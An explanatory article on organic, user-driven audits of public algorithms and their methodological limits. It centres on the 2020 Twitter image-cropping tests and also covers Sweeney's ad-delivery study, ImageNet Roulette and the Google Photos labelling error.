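# Organic Community Audits of Public Algorithms and Their Methodological Limits

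## What an algorithm audit is, and what makes one organic

An algorithm audit tests an automated system from the outside. The auditor feeds in chosen inputs, records the outputs and infers from the pattern how the system behaves. Expert researchers have run most of the published audits, following a plan. But ordinary people also test the public algorithms they encounter every day, such as feeds, search engines, image croppers and chatbots, and post what they find. In September 2020, for instance, Twitter users uploaded pictures with two faces set far apart to see which face the site's automatic cropping would keep. Nobody had organised them or given them a design. An organic audit is one that users start and direct themselves in this way. Researchers also call this everyday or user-driven auditing.

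### Testing from outside

Travel agents noticed a biased algorithm long before algorithm auditing had a name. SABRE, a booking system that American Airlines launched in 1960, came to show agents flights from many airlines. Agents and rival airlines noticed that the first flight listed was often an American Airlines flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Antitrust investigations followed, and in 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

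Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, start from this story but doubt that disclosure would do as much for a modern platform. Companies guard their code as a trade secret, and even published code may reveal little, because what a program does depends on the data it receives. Reddit, a discussion site, has made most of its ranking code public, but expert programmers still disagreed openly about what one part of it did. Investigators learned more by running data through the code and examining the results.

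Sandvig and colleagues took their method from the audit study, which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords. Researchers send out applicants, real or invented, who match in everything relevant except one trait. In the best-known example, which Sweeney (2013) recounts in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with virtually identical résumés, some under names common among black Americans and some under names common among white Americans. Résumés with the white names received 50% more callbacks. Because the researchers assigned the names to employers at random, other differences between employers should even out across the two groups. Tests with hired actors are harder to interpret because two people never differ in only one trait.

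The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, and no single landlord mattered much. An algorithm audit applies the method online, usually to one company's system, and that company has a strong incentive to resist.

### Five designs

Sandvig and colleagues describe five ways to run an algorithm audit, and later reviewers have largely kept their list. In one of these, the code audit, researchers obtain the program and study it directly. This method has problems with secrecy and data, and publishing code can also help spammers, which is why Reddit keeps part of its code private.

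In a noninvasive user audit, researchers survey people about what they have seen on a platform, or ask them to share their searches and results. The researchers don't manipulate anything, so if they find that poorer users get worse results, the difference could have several causes. The sample also has to include enough people from every relevant group. Memory is unreliable too, and Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates as high as 50% in other survey research that compared reported with measured behaviour.

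In a scraping audit, researchers write a script that sends repeated queries and saves the answers. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this approach to count 76,897 micro-genres of film in Netflix's recommendation system. It suits information that is already public, but it too lacks random assignment. In 2014 it also carried legal risk in the United States, where the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime.

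The sock puppet audit is the closest to the résumé experiment. The researcher uses programs to impersonate users, often through false accounts, and decides exactly how the accounts differ. This method involves deception, puts false data into a live system and carries the same legal risk.

A crowdsourced audit replaces the programs with hired people. Researchers recruit testers through a marketplace for small paid tasks, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and tell them what to search for and what to save. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising design, because a person using a website rarely breaks its terms. They also imagined a version with volunteers, the collaborative audit, and had found a rough precursor on a site called BiddingForTravel. Priceline let travellers name their own price for a hotel room, and its customers used BiddingForTravel to report what they had bid and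 whether the bid had succeeded. From the pooled reports, they alleged that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was probably false. Sandvig and colleagues called the exercise informal and suggested that a slightly more systematic approach would make its conclusions sounder.

### What a systematic audit settles in advance

"Systematic" here means that the auditor makes five decisions before seeing the results. Suppose someone suspects that a search engine shows women fewer adverts for well-paid jobs. The auditor first turns that suspicion into a precise question, then defines the population of inputs, meaning which accounts will run which searches on which days. For the comparison and the measure, the auditor might compare accounts that are identical except for the stated gender, and measure the share of adverts that offer more than a certain salary. The fifth decision is the analysis,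 which is the calculation the auditor will use to judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. An auditor who makes these choices after seeing the results can usually find a comparison to support either conclusion.

Published work meets this standard to varying degrees. For a review of algorithm audits, *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) screened more than 500 papers and kept 62. To qualify, a study had to examine a system in public use and make evidence-based claims with "well-defined outcome metrics". Bandy accepted qualitative analysis as well as experiments, so these criteria were less strict than the full list of five decisions. The review still excluded nine studies of how people experience an algorithm, because their researchers had not audited the algorithm itself. In a summary of the review, Paudel (2022) notes that the successful audits each had a specific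 behaviour to look for, a compelling baseline and carefully made metrics.

### The organic audit

Users who test an algorithm because something seemed odd have made few or none of these decisions. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) were the first to treat what such users do as a form of auditing in its own right. They define it as the ways everyday users "detect, understand, and/or interrogate problematic machine behaviors" through their day-to-day use of a system, and collect 15 cases, from image search to credit cards.

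A typical organic audit starts when someone happens on a strange output and tells others, some of whom guess at the cause and experiment. Researchers call these guesses folk theories, meaning users' informal explanations of how an algorithm works. On Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, owners noticed that good reviews vanished from their pages after they turned down a sales call about advertising. Their folk theory was that Yelp punished businesses that did not pay. Others on the site's forums proposed that the filter was removing reviews by people who looked fake because they had no profile picture or few friends. Some reviewers then visited businesses and posted reviews to see if these would stay visible. Even a wrong folk theory can be useful, because it gives people something to test next.

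Shen and colleagues place their cases along three dimensions. Algorithmic expertise ranges from the Yelp owners, who needed none, to professors who study bias. Collectiveness is the extent to which people work together. Many users of the hotel site Booking.com separately discovered that the lowest possible ratings still produced a score of 2.5 out of 10, but the site gave them few ways to talk to one another, so the audit was large but not very collective. Organicness is the extent to which users, rather than researchers, companies or journalists, run the process.

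In an organic audit, users control the process: they decide what to test, argue about it and change their approach. In a crowdsourced audit, by contrast, researchers divide the work into small tasks that workers do independently, often without knowing the overall purpose. In a paid bounty, a company sets the terms, inviting people to find faults in its system and rewarding the best reports.

The line between an audit and a complaint is harder to draw. DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024), in *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, sorted 169 responses to algorithmic harm from 96 documented cases. They put investigating an algorithm's behaviour in one category, and complaining to the powerful, publicising the harm and organising with fellow users in others. The Yelp owners did several of these things. They were auditing when they compared what happened to reviews before and after a sales call.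 The almost 700 reports that business owners filed with the US Federal Trade Commission were complaints, which a person could file without testing anything.

Professionals sort audits by who carries them out. The developer of a system runs a first-party audit, a paid contractor with inside access runs a second-party audit, and outsiders with no contract run a third-party audit. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, count user-driven audits as a new kind of third-party audit, much less structured than those run by experts. They add that participants may have no explicit goal, or may not share one. A systematic audit cannot begin that way because it needs a question first.

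### Two hard cases

Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, searched for her own name and got an advert suggesting that she had been arrested. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records, and Sweeney found no arrest record for herself in its database. Searches for two other women called Latanya brought up similar adverts. Searches for three women called Kristen brought up no adverts from the company, although its database listed arrest records for two of them. Searches for three women called Jill brought up neutrally worded adverts, although all three had arrest records. Up to this point the work looks like any organic audit, and Sweeney calls the examples "handpicked".

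She then changed her method and set out to disprove the hypothesis that adverts suggesting arrest do not differ by race. She took 63 first names, nearly all from earlier research on names given mainly to black or mainly to white babies, and collected 2,184 full names of real people with those first names. In September and October 2012 she searched for each full name on google.com and on reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's adverts, clearing the browser's stored data before every search.

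| Site | Adverts suggesting arrest, black-identifying names | Adverts suggesting arrest, white-identifying names |
|---|---|---|
| reuters.com | 291 of 488 (60%) | 308 of 638 (48%) |
| google.com | 335 of 366 (92%) | 53 of 66 (80%) |

The table counts only Instant Checkmate's adverts. If race made no difference, gaps this large would turn up by chance less than once in a thousand tries on Reuters and less than once in a hundred on Google.

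Some names showed the opposite pattern. On Reuters, "Dustin", a name given mostly to white babies, drew arrest adverts 81% of the time, while "Imani", a mostly black name, drew neutral ones 75% of the time. A user who happened to compare only these two names could have posted the opposite finding in good faith. Even the full study did not establish the cause, since Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same advert text for groups of surnames, regardless of first name.

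Shen and colleagues list all of this as one everyday audit that began organically and later became organised. It seems clearer to count two audits, an organic one that an expert ran on a handful of names and a systematic one that grew out of it. The percentages, and the confidence they deserve, come entirely from the systematic audit.

ImageNet Roulette is awkward for a different reason. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures used to train image-recognition software. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, whose work combines research and art, trained a model only on its "person" categories, which include "failure", "loser" and a number of slurs. Visitors to their website uploaded a photograph and got it back with a label on each face. The site opened to the public in mid-September 2019 and closed on 27 September, when its makers felt they had made their point. Li and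 colleagues gathered 2,813 tweets about it.

Users picked the photographs, shared the labels and built on one another's findings without being assigned tasks. Shen and colleagues include the project for that reason. Li and colleagues do too, but describe it as "more top-down" than their other cases. The makers already knew what visitors would find, however. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen write that the offensive results were "by design".

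It is also doubtful that the tool was a public algorithm in the ordinary sense, because it was made to be exhibited. Researchers typically used ImageNet to recognise objects, and the part of it used for a well-known annual competition left out the "person" categories. Bandy dropped 13 studies from the review because their systems did not directly face the public, and might well have excluded an artwork too. ImageNet Roulette was a demonstration that users steered, and the labels they posted were good evidence about the dataset but weak evidence about any product then in use.

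### Where the definition is loose

Both cases qualify because Shen and colleagues define auditing very broadly. At one point they use the word for behaviour meant to "test and investigate" a system, but when they set the scope of the concept, they include any action by which users notice a problem, interpret it, question it or draw attention to it. Under the broader definition, a programmer named Alciné took part in an audit just by noticing that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends "gorillas". The same list of 15 cases includes Gender Shades, in which the researcher Joy Buolamwini formally measured the accuracy of several companies' gender-classification software. A reader who knows only that something is an "everyday audit" can therefore infer almost nothing about how strong its evidence is.

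The broad definition has a reasonable defence. Shen and colleagues present their work as exploratory, call the boundaries "somewhat fluid", and want to help designers build tools for people who have noticed something and might go on to test it. Leaving out the noticing would be a mistake for that purpose. The narrower definition, which requires somebody to try inputs and look at the results, works better for judging evidence.

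Some well-known cases are doubtful under the narrower standard. In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson tweeted that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns, and other customers replied with similar stories. Li and colleagues treat the episode as a user-driven audit but note that much of the evidence was testimony. The customers were reporting decisions they had already received, and none of them could reapply with only their sex changed. Most of what they produced was therefore a set of pooled complaints rather than an audit in the narrower sense.

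## How users tested Twitter's image cropping in 2020

In September 2020, many people tested whether Twitter's automatic cropping favoured white faces. Unlike the Apple Card customers, anyone with a Twitter account could upload a picture, look at the preview, change one detail and upload it again. Few organic audits are as well documented. Twitter later published its cropping code and a paper about it, so readers can also judge what each of the users' tests could show.

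### How the tool cropped a picture

Twitter cropped pictures that did not fit the space in its timeline. Until 2018, its software centred previews on the most prominent face it found. In a blog post that January, Twitter explained that this face detector often missed faces, sometimes found one where there was none, and was no help with pictures of anything else. The new tool predicted saliency, meaning how likely a person is to look at each part of an image. Researchers measure saliency with eye trackers, which record where people's eyes come to rest, and engineers can use the recordings to train a neural network to predict saliency in new pictures. People tend to look at faces, text, animals and areas of high contrast, so two faces in one picture could score differently because of a bright collar or a dark beard.

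Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, who all worked for Twitter, describe the cropping process in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). The software divides the picture into a grid of points, and the model gives each point a saliency score. A cropping program then trims either the width or the height to fit the shape of the preview, keeping the highest-scoring point in view. It repeats this for each shape that Twitter's apps and website need. If the scores on the left and right halves of the picture are almost mirror images of each other, the program crops to the centre instead.

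The program uses only the highest score. According to Yee and colleagues, when a picture contains several people, their scores usually differ only slightly. In their example, a group picture of AI researchers, using the second-highest point would have moved the crop from the bottom half to the top. Users saw only the crop, not the scores, so they couldn't tell whether a face had scored slightly higher than the others or much higher.

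The procedure also had no random element, so the same picture, cropped to the same shape, gave the same preview whoever uploaded it. If a thousand people reposted a picture and all saw the same face, they had confirmed the first person's report but still had only one result.

### Madland's screenshot

On 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a university manager in Vancouver, was trying to work out why Zoom kept removing a Black colleague's head when the colleague used a virtual background. He posted a screenshot on Twitter of the two of them side by side. On a phone, the preview showed only Madland, who is white.

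Shen and colleagues divide an everyday audit into four stages: initiation, awareness raising, hypothesising and testing, and remediation. Madland's discovery was the initiation, which usually happens by accident while someone is using a system normally, as it did here. But Madland was already posting about software that failed a Black man, and Shen and colleagues suggest that this had primed him to notice a second case.

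Madland was on the right of the screenshot, so the phone app might have been showing the right-hand side of any wide picture. When he swapped the two halves and posted the result, the preview showed him again, now on the left. This ruled out position as the explanation for this picture, but it did not rule out any other difference between the two halves, including the men's hair and glasses, the lighting and the background.

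Dantley Davis, Twitter's chief design officer, edited out Madland's facial hair and glasses, and the preview then showed the colleague, according to the BBC's *Twitter investigates racial bias in image previews*. In a tweet included in Refinery29's *Twitter Users Call Out Racial Bias In The Platform’s Photo Preview Generator* (2020), Davis said he thought the facial hair had mattered "because of the contrast with his skin". The edit showed that the crop could change without a change to either man's skin. Because Davis had removed both features at once, it did not show which of them mattered.

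Davis's edit did not rule out bias in the tool either. Dark hair stands out more against pale skin than against dark skin, so a model that responds to that contrast could still favour pale faces over many pictures. Yee and colleagues later made a similar suggestion, which they called speculative, about dark eyes in light-skinned faces. Contrast might be how a racial disparity arises, and the edit could not distinguish that possibility from a harmless quirk of one photograph.

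Another user in the thread, @NotAFile, made four attempts with pictures of a white man and a Black man. The preview showed the white man in three of them. If each preview were equally likely to show either man, the white man would appear in at least three of four almost a third of the time.

### Obama and McConnell

The next day a programmer named Tony Arcieri made a tall image to test the cropping. It had Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader of the US Senate, at one end and Barack Obama at the other, with a long white gap between them. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane later reported in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* that the strip was 583 pixels wide and 3,000 high. An ordinary preview could not fit both faces, so the crop had to leave one out. Arcieri wrote that he was "trying a horrible experiment" and posted two strips in the same tweet. One had McConnell on top and the other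 had Obama on top, but both previews showed McConnell.

Arcieri's test was cleaner than Madland's because it tried both orders at once and readers could check the result themselves, by looking at the previews in their own timelines and clicking to see the full strips. It also spread much further. Know Your Meme's *Twitter Image Thumbnail Racial Bias Controversy* (2020), a page on a site that documents internet trends, gives 62,200 retweets in two days for Arcieri's tweet and just over 1,800 in three days for Madland's. This is awareness raising, the stage at which people pass the finding on and some of those who hear of it join in. Joining in was easy because anyone could paste two other faces into Arcieri's strip, and they could both post the new test and argue about it on Twitter.

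An earlier complaint about Twitter's cropping drew few participants. In January 2019 a technology news site tweeted an article with a picture of two women and two men, and the preview cut off both women's heads and showed their chests. A user pointed this out, but much of the conversation that followed was about whether Twitter or the news site was to blame. The complaint resurfaced in September 2020, when over a thousand people liked a tweet about it but hardly anyone ran a test. The people who started the two audits had followings of similar size. Shen and colleagues wonder whether the 2019 case gave users too little to imitate and remix, or whether the Black Lives Matter movement had made people more alert to race in 2020, but they leave the question open. The first explanation seems more useful, since Arcieri had given people a test they could copy.

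People replying to Arcieri soon offered other explanations. One was that the tool might favour red, since McConnell was wearing a red tie and Obama a blue one. Arcieri swapped the colours of the ties, and McConnell appeared in both previews again, so tie colour had not determined which of these two faces Twitter's tool showed. The suggestion was still reasonable. When Prabhu and colleagues ran the original strip through Apple's cropping software, the most salient point fell on McConnell's red tie. Swapping the colours was a good test because it changed one small feature and left the faces alone. But the two photographs still differed in expression, lighting and size. Obama's was 838 pixels high and McConnell's 936, a difference that is hard to notice by eye.

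Arcieri then followed another user's suggestion and inverted the strip's colours, as in a photographic negative. This time the preview showed Obama.

People understandably found this persuasive, because Obama's skin was now the lighter of the two. The result does count against some of the rival explanations. A negative preserves the size of each photograph, the shape of each face, the width of each smile and the size of the brightness difference between neighbouring points, so none of these can have determined the crop on its own. But inversion also changed the suits, the ties and the backgrounds, and turned the white gap black. The model may not even recognise a face in negative as a face. Arcieri's test therefore could not separate the effect of skin tone from the effects of the other changes.

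A user named Jack Philipson then added more Obamas and removed the white space, and the preview still showed McConnell. This result was largely predictable, even though it looked damning. The crop followed the single highest-scoring point, and several copies of a lower-scoring face do not add up to a higher score. The test would have meant more for a cropping program that adds up the scores across a region, as some do. Philipson did show that the result did not depend on the white gap.

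Other variations did not change the result. PetaPixel's *Twitter's Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020) mentions users who attached the two strips in the opposite order or reversed the order of the names in the tweet. These tests ruled out explanations that were already unlikely, because the cropping tool worked only from the picture.

Then Kim Sherrell, another user, suggested that the smile was responsible and that a photograph of Obama with a "higher contrast smile" might win. It did, in whichever order the pictures appeared. This result deserved more attention, because it showed that the tool did not always prefer the white man, even when comparing these two men in photographs that had not been turned into negatives. However, Sherrell had replaced the whole photograph, so the smile was only one of several possible reasons.

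Prabhu and colleagues later found that Google's cropping software, set to the same shape, would have picked Obama from Arcieri's original strip. In their own experiments with such strips, they could greatly change the results by altering the lighting, the background or the ratio of height to width. Anyone could reproduce the McConnell result, but it depended on those two photographs in that layout. Further edits to this one strip could not show whether lighter faces were chosen more often across many photographs.

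### Cartoons, dogs and contrary results

By 20 September people were testing the crop on many other pairs of light and dark subjects. Jordan Simonovski posted Lenny and Carl, a white and a Black character from *The Simpsons*, and another user posted a white Labrador and a black one. The Independent reported that the preview also tended to show the lighter cartoon characters and dogs.

Know Your Meme lists these tests as parodies, and many people surely meant them as jokes, but they were still informative. Cartoon characters have flat, even colouring, so differences in camera exposure or studio lighting cannot explain the result. Dogs have no race in the human sense, so if a model chooses a pale labrador over a dark one, it could also favour pale human faces because it responds to lightness or contrast, without having learned anything about race. The tests could not show whether the model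 responded to lightness or to contrast, or whether the same thing was happening with photographs of people, though the cause would not have mattered much to anyone who was being cropped out.

Users could separate the effects of lightness and contrast by changing the background, because a pale face stands out against a dark wall and a dark face against a pale one. They tried different background shades and colours. One user, @himgajria, proposed that the crop followed brightness and density of colour, and Davis agreed that the brightness of the background sometimes played a part. Yee and colleagues later found some support for this in their collection of celebrity photographs. Most of the backgrounds were dark, which would make light skin more conspicuous, but they did not consider the question settled. Settling it would have required testing many pairs of faces, with each pair shown on both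 dark and light backgrounds.

Some users tried to hold the person constant. Given two photographs of Michael Jackson, whose skin became much lighter over the years, the preview showed the one with lighter skin. Using the same person ruled out identity as an explanation, but not age, clothing or lighting. Someone then sent the pair to DistortBot, an automatic account that warps pictures. Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020) reports that the face was no longer recognisable, but the preview still showed the area where the lighter-skinned face had been. Evidently, the preview could select that area in this pair without a recognisable face.

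That matched what people were learning about the tool from other sources. Zehan Wang, who led an engineering team at Twitter, told users that the cropping did not use facial recognition. Bianca Kastl, a developer in Germany, explained that it probably relied on saliency, which Twitter's 2018 blog post confirmed. Within about two days, users had moved from guesses about red ties to the correct general mechanism. They relied partly on Wang and the blog post, since previews alone could not have revealed how the scoring worked.

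Other tests gave contrary results. Jeremy Merrill did not find the pattern in pictures of Barack Obama, Raphael Warnock, George W. Bush and Donald Trump, though he called the experiment inconclusive in a tweet that The Next Web (2020) reproduced. In *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?*, Höppner (2020) reported two tests by the German broadcaster DW, one pairing the footballers Jérôme Boateng and Bastian Schweinsteiger and the other pairing the actors Will Smith and Tom Cruise. Both times the preview showed the Black man. Davis posted another comparison, in which he gave both men the same suit and covered their hands, and added that it was "not a scientific test" because it was a single example.

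Like Arcieri's, each of these results refutes the claim that the tool always picked the white face, but none rules out that it did so more often than not.

### How the crowd reasoned

Parag Agrawal, Twitter's chief technology officer, praised the users' work as a "public, open, and rigorous test". It was public and open, and parts of it were rigorous. Madland and Arcieri swapped the positions of the people in their pictures, a routine experimental control called counterbalancing. The tie test changed only one feature. Sherrell stated a hypothesis and then posted a result that could have contradicted it. People posted their pictures along with the previews, so doubters could quickly repeat the tests, and several did. Shen and colleagues describe users building on one another's suggestions and countering them with new evidence, much as a small research group does when it works well.

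Users' reasoning was weaker when they generalized from one picture to the whole tool. They chose their pictures by hand, often because the people in them were famous or the pairing was funny. They tested most rival explanations on a single pair, so they had ruled out the tie, for example, only for Obama and McConnell. Several of the most striking tests, such as the negative and the new photograph of Obama, changed many features at once. Users who got a dull preview also had no particular reason to post it.

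Users also had no shared record of their results. In all the cases they studied closely, Shen and colleagues found that users lacked a good way to keep track of one another's findings. In the cropping case, the evidence was split among Arcieri's thread, Madland's thread and many separate tweets. Someone who read only Arcieri's thread would have seen the crop pick McConnell repeatedly, and might never have seen Merrill's test with four politicians.

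Some participants understood that one example could not establish a systematic difference, and Yee and colleagues cite a user who warned of this at the time. The researcher Vinay Prabhu, later the lead author of the study of Arcieri's strip, responded with a planned test of 92 pictures of standardised faces. By then the audit was becoming more systematic, as Sweeney's did when she stopped picking names by hand.

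The four stages do not capture this back-and-forth very well. Madland formed a hypothesis and tested it before his finding had spread, and Davis was promising a fix while users were still arguing about ties. Shen and colleagues allow for audits that follow the stages out of order or stop before the last one. The scheme is best read as a list of things that happen in such audits. It does not explain why some complaints reach the final stage and others are dropped after a few replies.

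### Twitter's replies

Remediation, the final stage, includes publicity, legal action and changes to the system. Twitter officially responded on 20 September that it had "tested for bias before shipping the model" and found no evidence of racial or gender bias, according to the statement printed in CBS News' *Twitter users say the platform crops out Black faces* (2020). It added that it clearly had more analysis to do, and promised to publish its work so that others could check it. Individual employees were less guarded. Davis told one critic that "it's 100% our fault", and said in another tweet that Twitter should stop cropping pictures altogether, as VentureBeat reported. Wang told users that 2017 tests with pairs of faces had found no significant bias between ethnicities or genders, and that the company would review those tests.

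Twitter described those tests on 1 October in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). Its staff had compared white faces separately with Black, Indian and Asian faces, and male faces with female ones. In each trial, they combined two faces into one image in random order, computed the saliency scores and noted which face contained the point with the highest score. They ran 200 trials for each of the four comparisons.

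Twitter's test had the same basic design as Arcieri's, placing two faces in one picture and checking which one the tool favored. Twitter ran many trials where Arcieri had used one pair, and its staff could read the scores directly. But the post did not give the counts, so outsiders could not tell whether "no bias" meant an even split or a gap that Twitter considered too small to matter. Twitter now called it "an oversight" not to have published the method when it launched the tool. It maintained that its analyses had not shown racial or gender bias, but accepted that automatic cropping carried "a potential for harm".

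In the same post, Twitter promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to give people more control. Photos would look the same in a published tweet as they did while the user was writing it. Twitter allowed for possible exceptions, such as photos that were "really long or wide".

In March 2021 Twitter began testing a version of its iPhone and Android apps that showed photos of standard proportions in full, and it then released this version to everyone. The company explained the decision on 19 May in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), which also reported a new, larger audit that had found modest differences in favour of white faces and of women. Twitter did not try to repair the model. It argued that even an unbiased crop would prevent people from presenting themselves as they wished, and that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people".

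Twitter spoke of reducing its dependence on machine learning, though news reports generally said it had dropped the algorithm. The release Twitter described covered only photos of standard proportions in its two phone apps, which excluded strips as tall as Arcieri's.

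## What users notice that formal tests miss, and what one example proves

Twitter tested its cropping tool for racial and gender bias before release and found none, but users later gave it reason to re-examine the tool. Shen and colleagues see this as a common pattern. They argue that ordinary users are well placed to find faults that experts miss, because users bring lived experience, meet the system in real situations, can discuss what they find, and decide for themselves what to test. The very large number of users also makes a big difference when a fault is rare, though Shen and colleagues do not list this advantage.

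### Lived experience

People notice errors most easily in things they know well. A computer engineer named Rezanasab saw that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" in English when the message was addressed to people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. Most people who need a translation from Persian can't read the original, so they couldn't have noticed the error. After Rezanasab pointed it out, other users tried their own examples and found the same error for some other countries.

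Development teams have similar gaps in their knowledge. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies and surveyed another 267 people who work on such products. One developer worked on image captioning software that, customers complained, recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major celebrities from others. The obvious remedy was to add more pictures. The developer said, "Beyoncé, I know what she looks like," but nobody on the team knew what all the misidentified celebrities looked like.

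In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) watched 23 people from varied backgrounds look for harmful behaviour in algorithms. In interviews of about an hour, participants thought aloud while they searched Google Images for a librarian, a thug, one person nagging another, a beautiful woman and a wedding. The researchers had picked these searches because they expected biased results. Participants usually spotted the expected problem, and some spotted others. Many, for instance, pointed to the lack of disabled people in the wedding pictures. Eleven participants drew on their own identity as they searched. A plus-size participant noticed the narrow range of bodies in pictures of a "group of people", and an Indian participant said the weddings were not accurate for India.

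Participants then kept a diary for 14 days. Twenty-two of them sent in 160 reports of possible harm, 74 from their everyday use of websites and apps and 86 from deliberate searching. The researchers then held four workshops of three to five participants each to discuss a selection of the reports, most of which came from the 77 that described a problem as both algorithmic and harmful.

Ordinary people can evidently produce plenty of leads, but it is harder to tell how good those leads were. DeVos and colleagues paid $5 a report, up to $30, and encouraged people to send in cases they were unsure about. They did not have the reports independently checked or have experts search the same sites, so the study cannot show that users find things experts miss. They also saw some participants search for a term because they expected bias, then conclude with little or no evidence that they had been right.

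Workshop participants noticed some of these weaknesses. One group discussed a report that a Google Images search for "pretty ear piercings" had returned only white women, and a participant wondered whether the pictures came from a company's advert instead. Another group wanted to know a user's age, gender and search history before judging the complaint that YouTube kept recommending videos by or for male game developers.

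### Use in real settings

Some faults appear only when people use a system for their own purposes. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent many months finding and reducing racial and gender bias in its captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques, synagogues and other religious sites as "churches". Shen and colleagues attribute the story to an earlier interview study by Holstein and colleagues. Kenneth Holstein is an author of both papers, but the earlier one does not include the story, so readers have only this brief account.

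Image captions are particularly hard to test in advance. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) explains that image-tagging software uses a fixed set of labels, whereas captioning software can typically generate any word. A tester could go through a list of labels and identify which would be offensive on which pictures, but nobody can do that for every possible sentence.

The survey suggests that late discoveries are common. Of Holstein and colleagues' respondents, 51% rated it at least "very" accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release, despite running user studies. An engineer who worked on image classification said that "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". A researcher on a chatbot team said that its user studies brought in eight or ten people at a time, who could not represent everybody. Holstein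 and colleagues recruited respondents through their own contacts and social media, so the 51% may not hold for the industry as a whole.

Formal tests did find some serious faults. The developer who could not name the celebrities also credited a carefully built set of test pictures with revealing that the software often labelled female doctors as nurses. The team had chosen the pictures to expose problems it had discussed beforehand, so it could not choose any for problems that nobody had thought of.

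In other cases the fault does not exist until people use the system. Microsoft set up its chatbot Tay to learn from conversations on Twitter. Users interacted with it in ways its developers had not foreseen, and within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and misogynistic messages and Microsoft shut it down. To discover this before release, Microsoft's testers would have had to interact with Tay much as those users did.

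Users lose their advantage when they never see the system at work. DeVos and colleagues give the example of software that helps officials decide child welfare cases or predict who will reoffend. The officials see its output, but the affected families and defendants may not know that an algorithm has harmed them, and they cannot test it with different inputs.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose that a fault occurs once in every 100,000 uses, and that a company runs 1,000 tests that resemble ordinary use. The chance that at least one test reveals the fault is

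1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. If people use the released system 10 million times a day, the same fault should appear about 100 times a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing it even once before release, the company would need about 300,000 tests.

Many people who encounter a fault won't recognise it, and most of those who do won't post about it. But even if only one encounter in a thousand led to a public post, there would be a post every ten days on average, and a 95% chance of at least one within 30 days.

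This comparison understates what testers can find when they have a particular fault in mind. Suppose that one picture in 10,000 shows a mosque, and that a captioning system gets one in ten of those wrong. The fault occurs only once in 100,000 uses, but a tester who thinks of mosques can collect 50 pictures of them and have a better than 99% chance of finding it. Testers are therefore most likely to miss a rare fault when they would not think to look for it. Varied experience is most useful in those cases, so the argument from numbers works best when combined with the argument from lived experience, since a million users who all knew as little about mosques as the developers would help much less.

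When many people use an algorithm, someone is likely to find a fault, but a single example doesn't show how common the fault is. A widely shared post might show something that happens once in 100 uses or once in 100 million, especially since people tend to share the most striking results.

### Existence claims and comparison claims

How much a single example proves depends on the claim. "Twitter cropped out this man" is an existence claim, meaning that an algorithm produced a certain output at least once. One authentic example proves it, and no number of unremarkable results can refute it. "Twitter's cropping favours white faces" is a comparison claim, meaning that an algorithm treats one group or input differently from another overall. Testing it requires many comparable cases on each side, because it concerns two rates.

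Shen and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction between "instance-based" and "comparison-based" auditing. In instance-based cases, a single observation justifies asking for a fix. This requires slightly more than an existence claim, because people also have to agree that the output should never occur. One irrelevant search result proves that a search engine can make a mistake, but few people would expect the company to do anything about it.

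When a complaint arrives, a company also has to judge whether it reflects a single odd result or a wider problem, and it may not be able to tell without more examples. A manager of a translation system told Holstein and colleagues that it would be much easier to get co-workers to accept and solve a problem if someone could supply "a hundred examples" of it. Of the survey respondents asked, 62% said that tools for finding more instances of a reported problem would be very or extremely useful.

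### Google Photos

Programmer Jacky Alciné noticed that Google Photos, then a new app, had grouped pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, under the label "gorillas." He tweeted a screenshot at the end of June 2015. NDTV reported that he chose Twitter because he thought a public post would get a quicker fix.

He was right about that. Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer at Google, replied within about two hours and asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Google could therefore look for the cause in its own records instead of relying on the screenshot. The company soon told reporters it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to The Express Tribune's *Google apologises after photo app tags black couple as 'gorillas'* (2015).

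One case was enough here because racists have long compared Black people to apes, which made the label a grave insult however rarely the app applied it. As Shen and colleagues point out, users did not need to show that most photographs of Black people got this label, or that Black people got it more often than white people. Zunger evidently agreed, describing the error as one of the bugs "you 'never' want to see happen", as quoted in International Business Times' *Google racist blunder*.

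The screenshot did not show whether the app generally made more mistakes with Black people than with other people. Zunger said the app had previously tagged people of all races as dogs, "for similar reasons", which suggests that it had trouble recognising people of any colour. But he also said Google was working on better recognition of dark-skinned faces, which suggests that the trouble was worse for some people. To measure the difference, someone would have had to count the errors in many photographs of each group.

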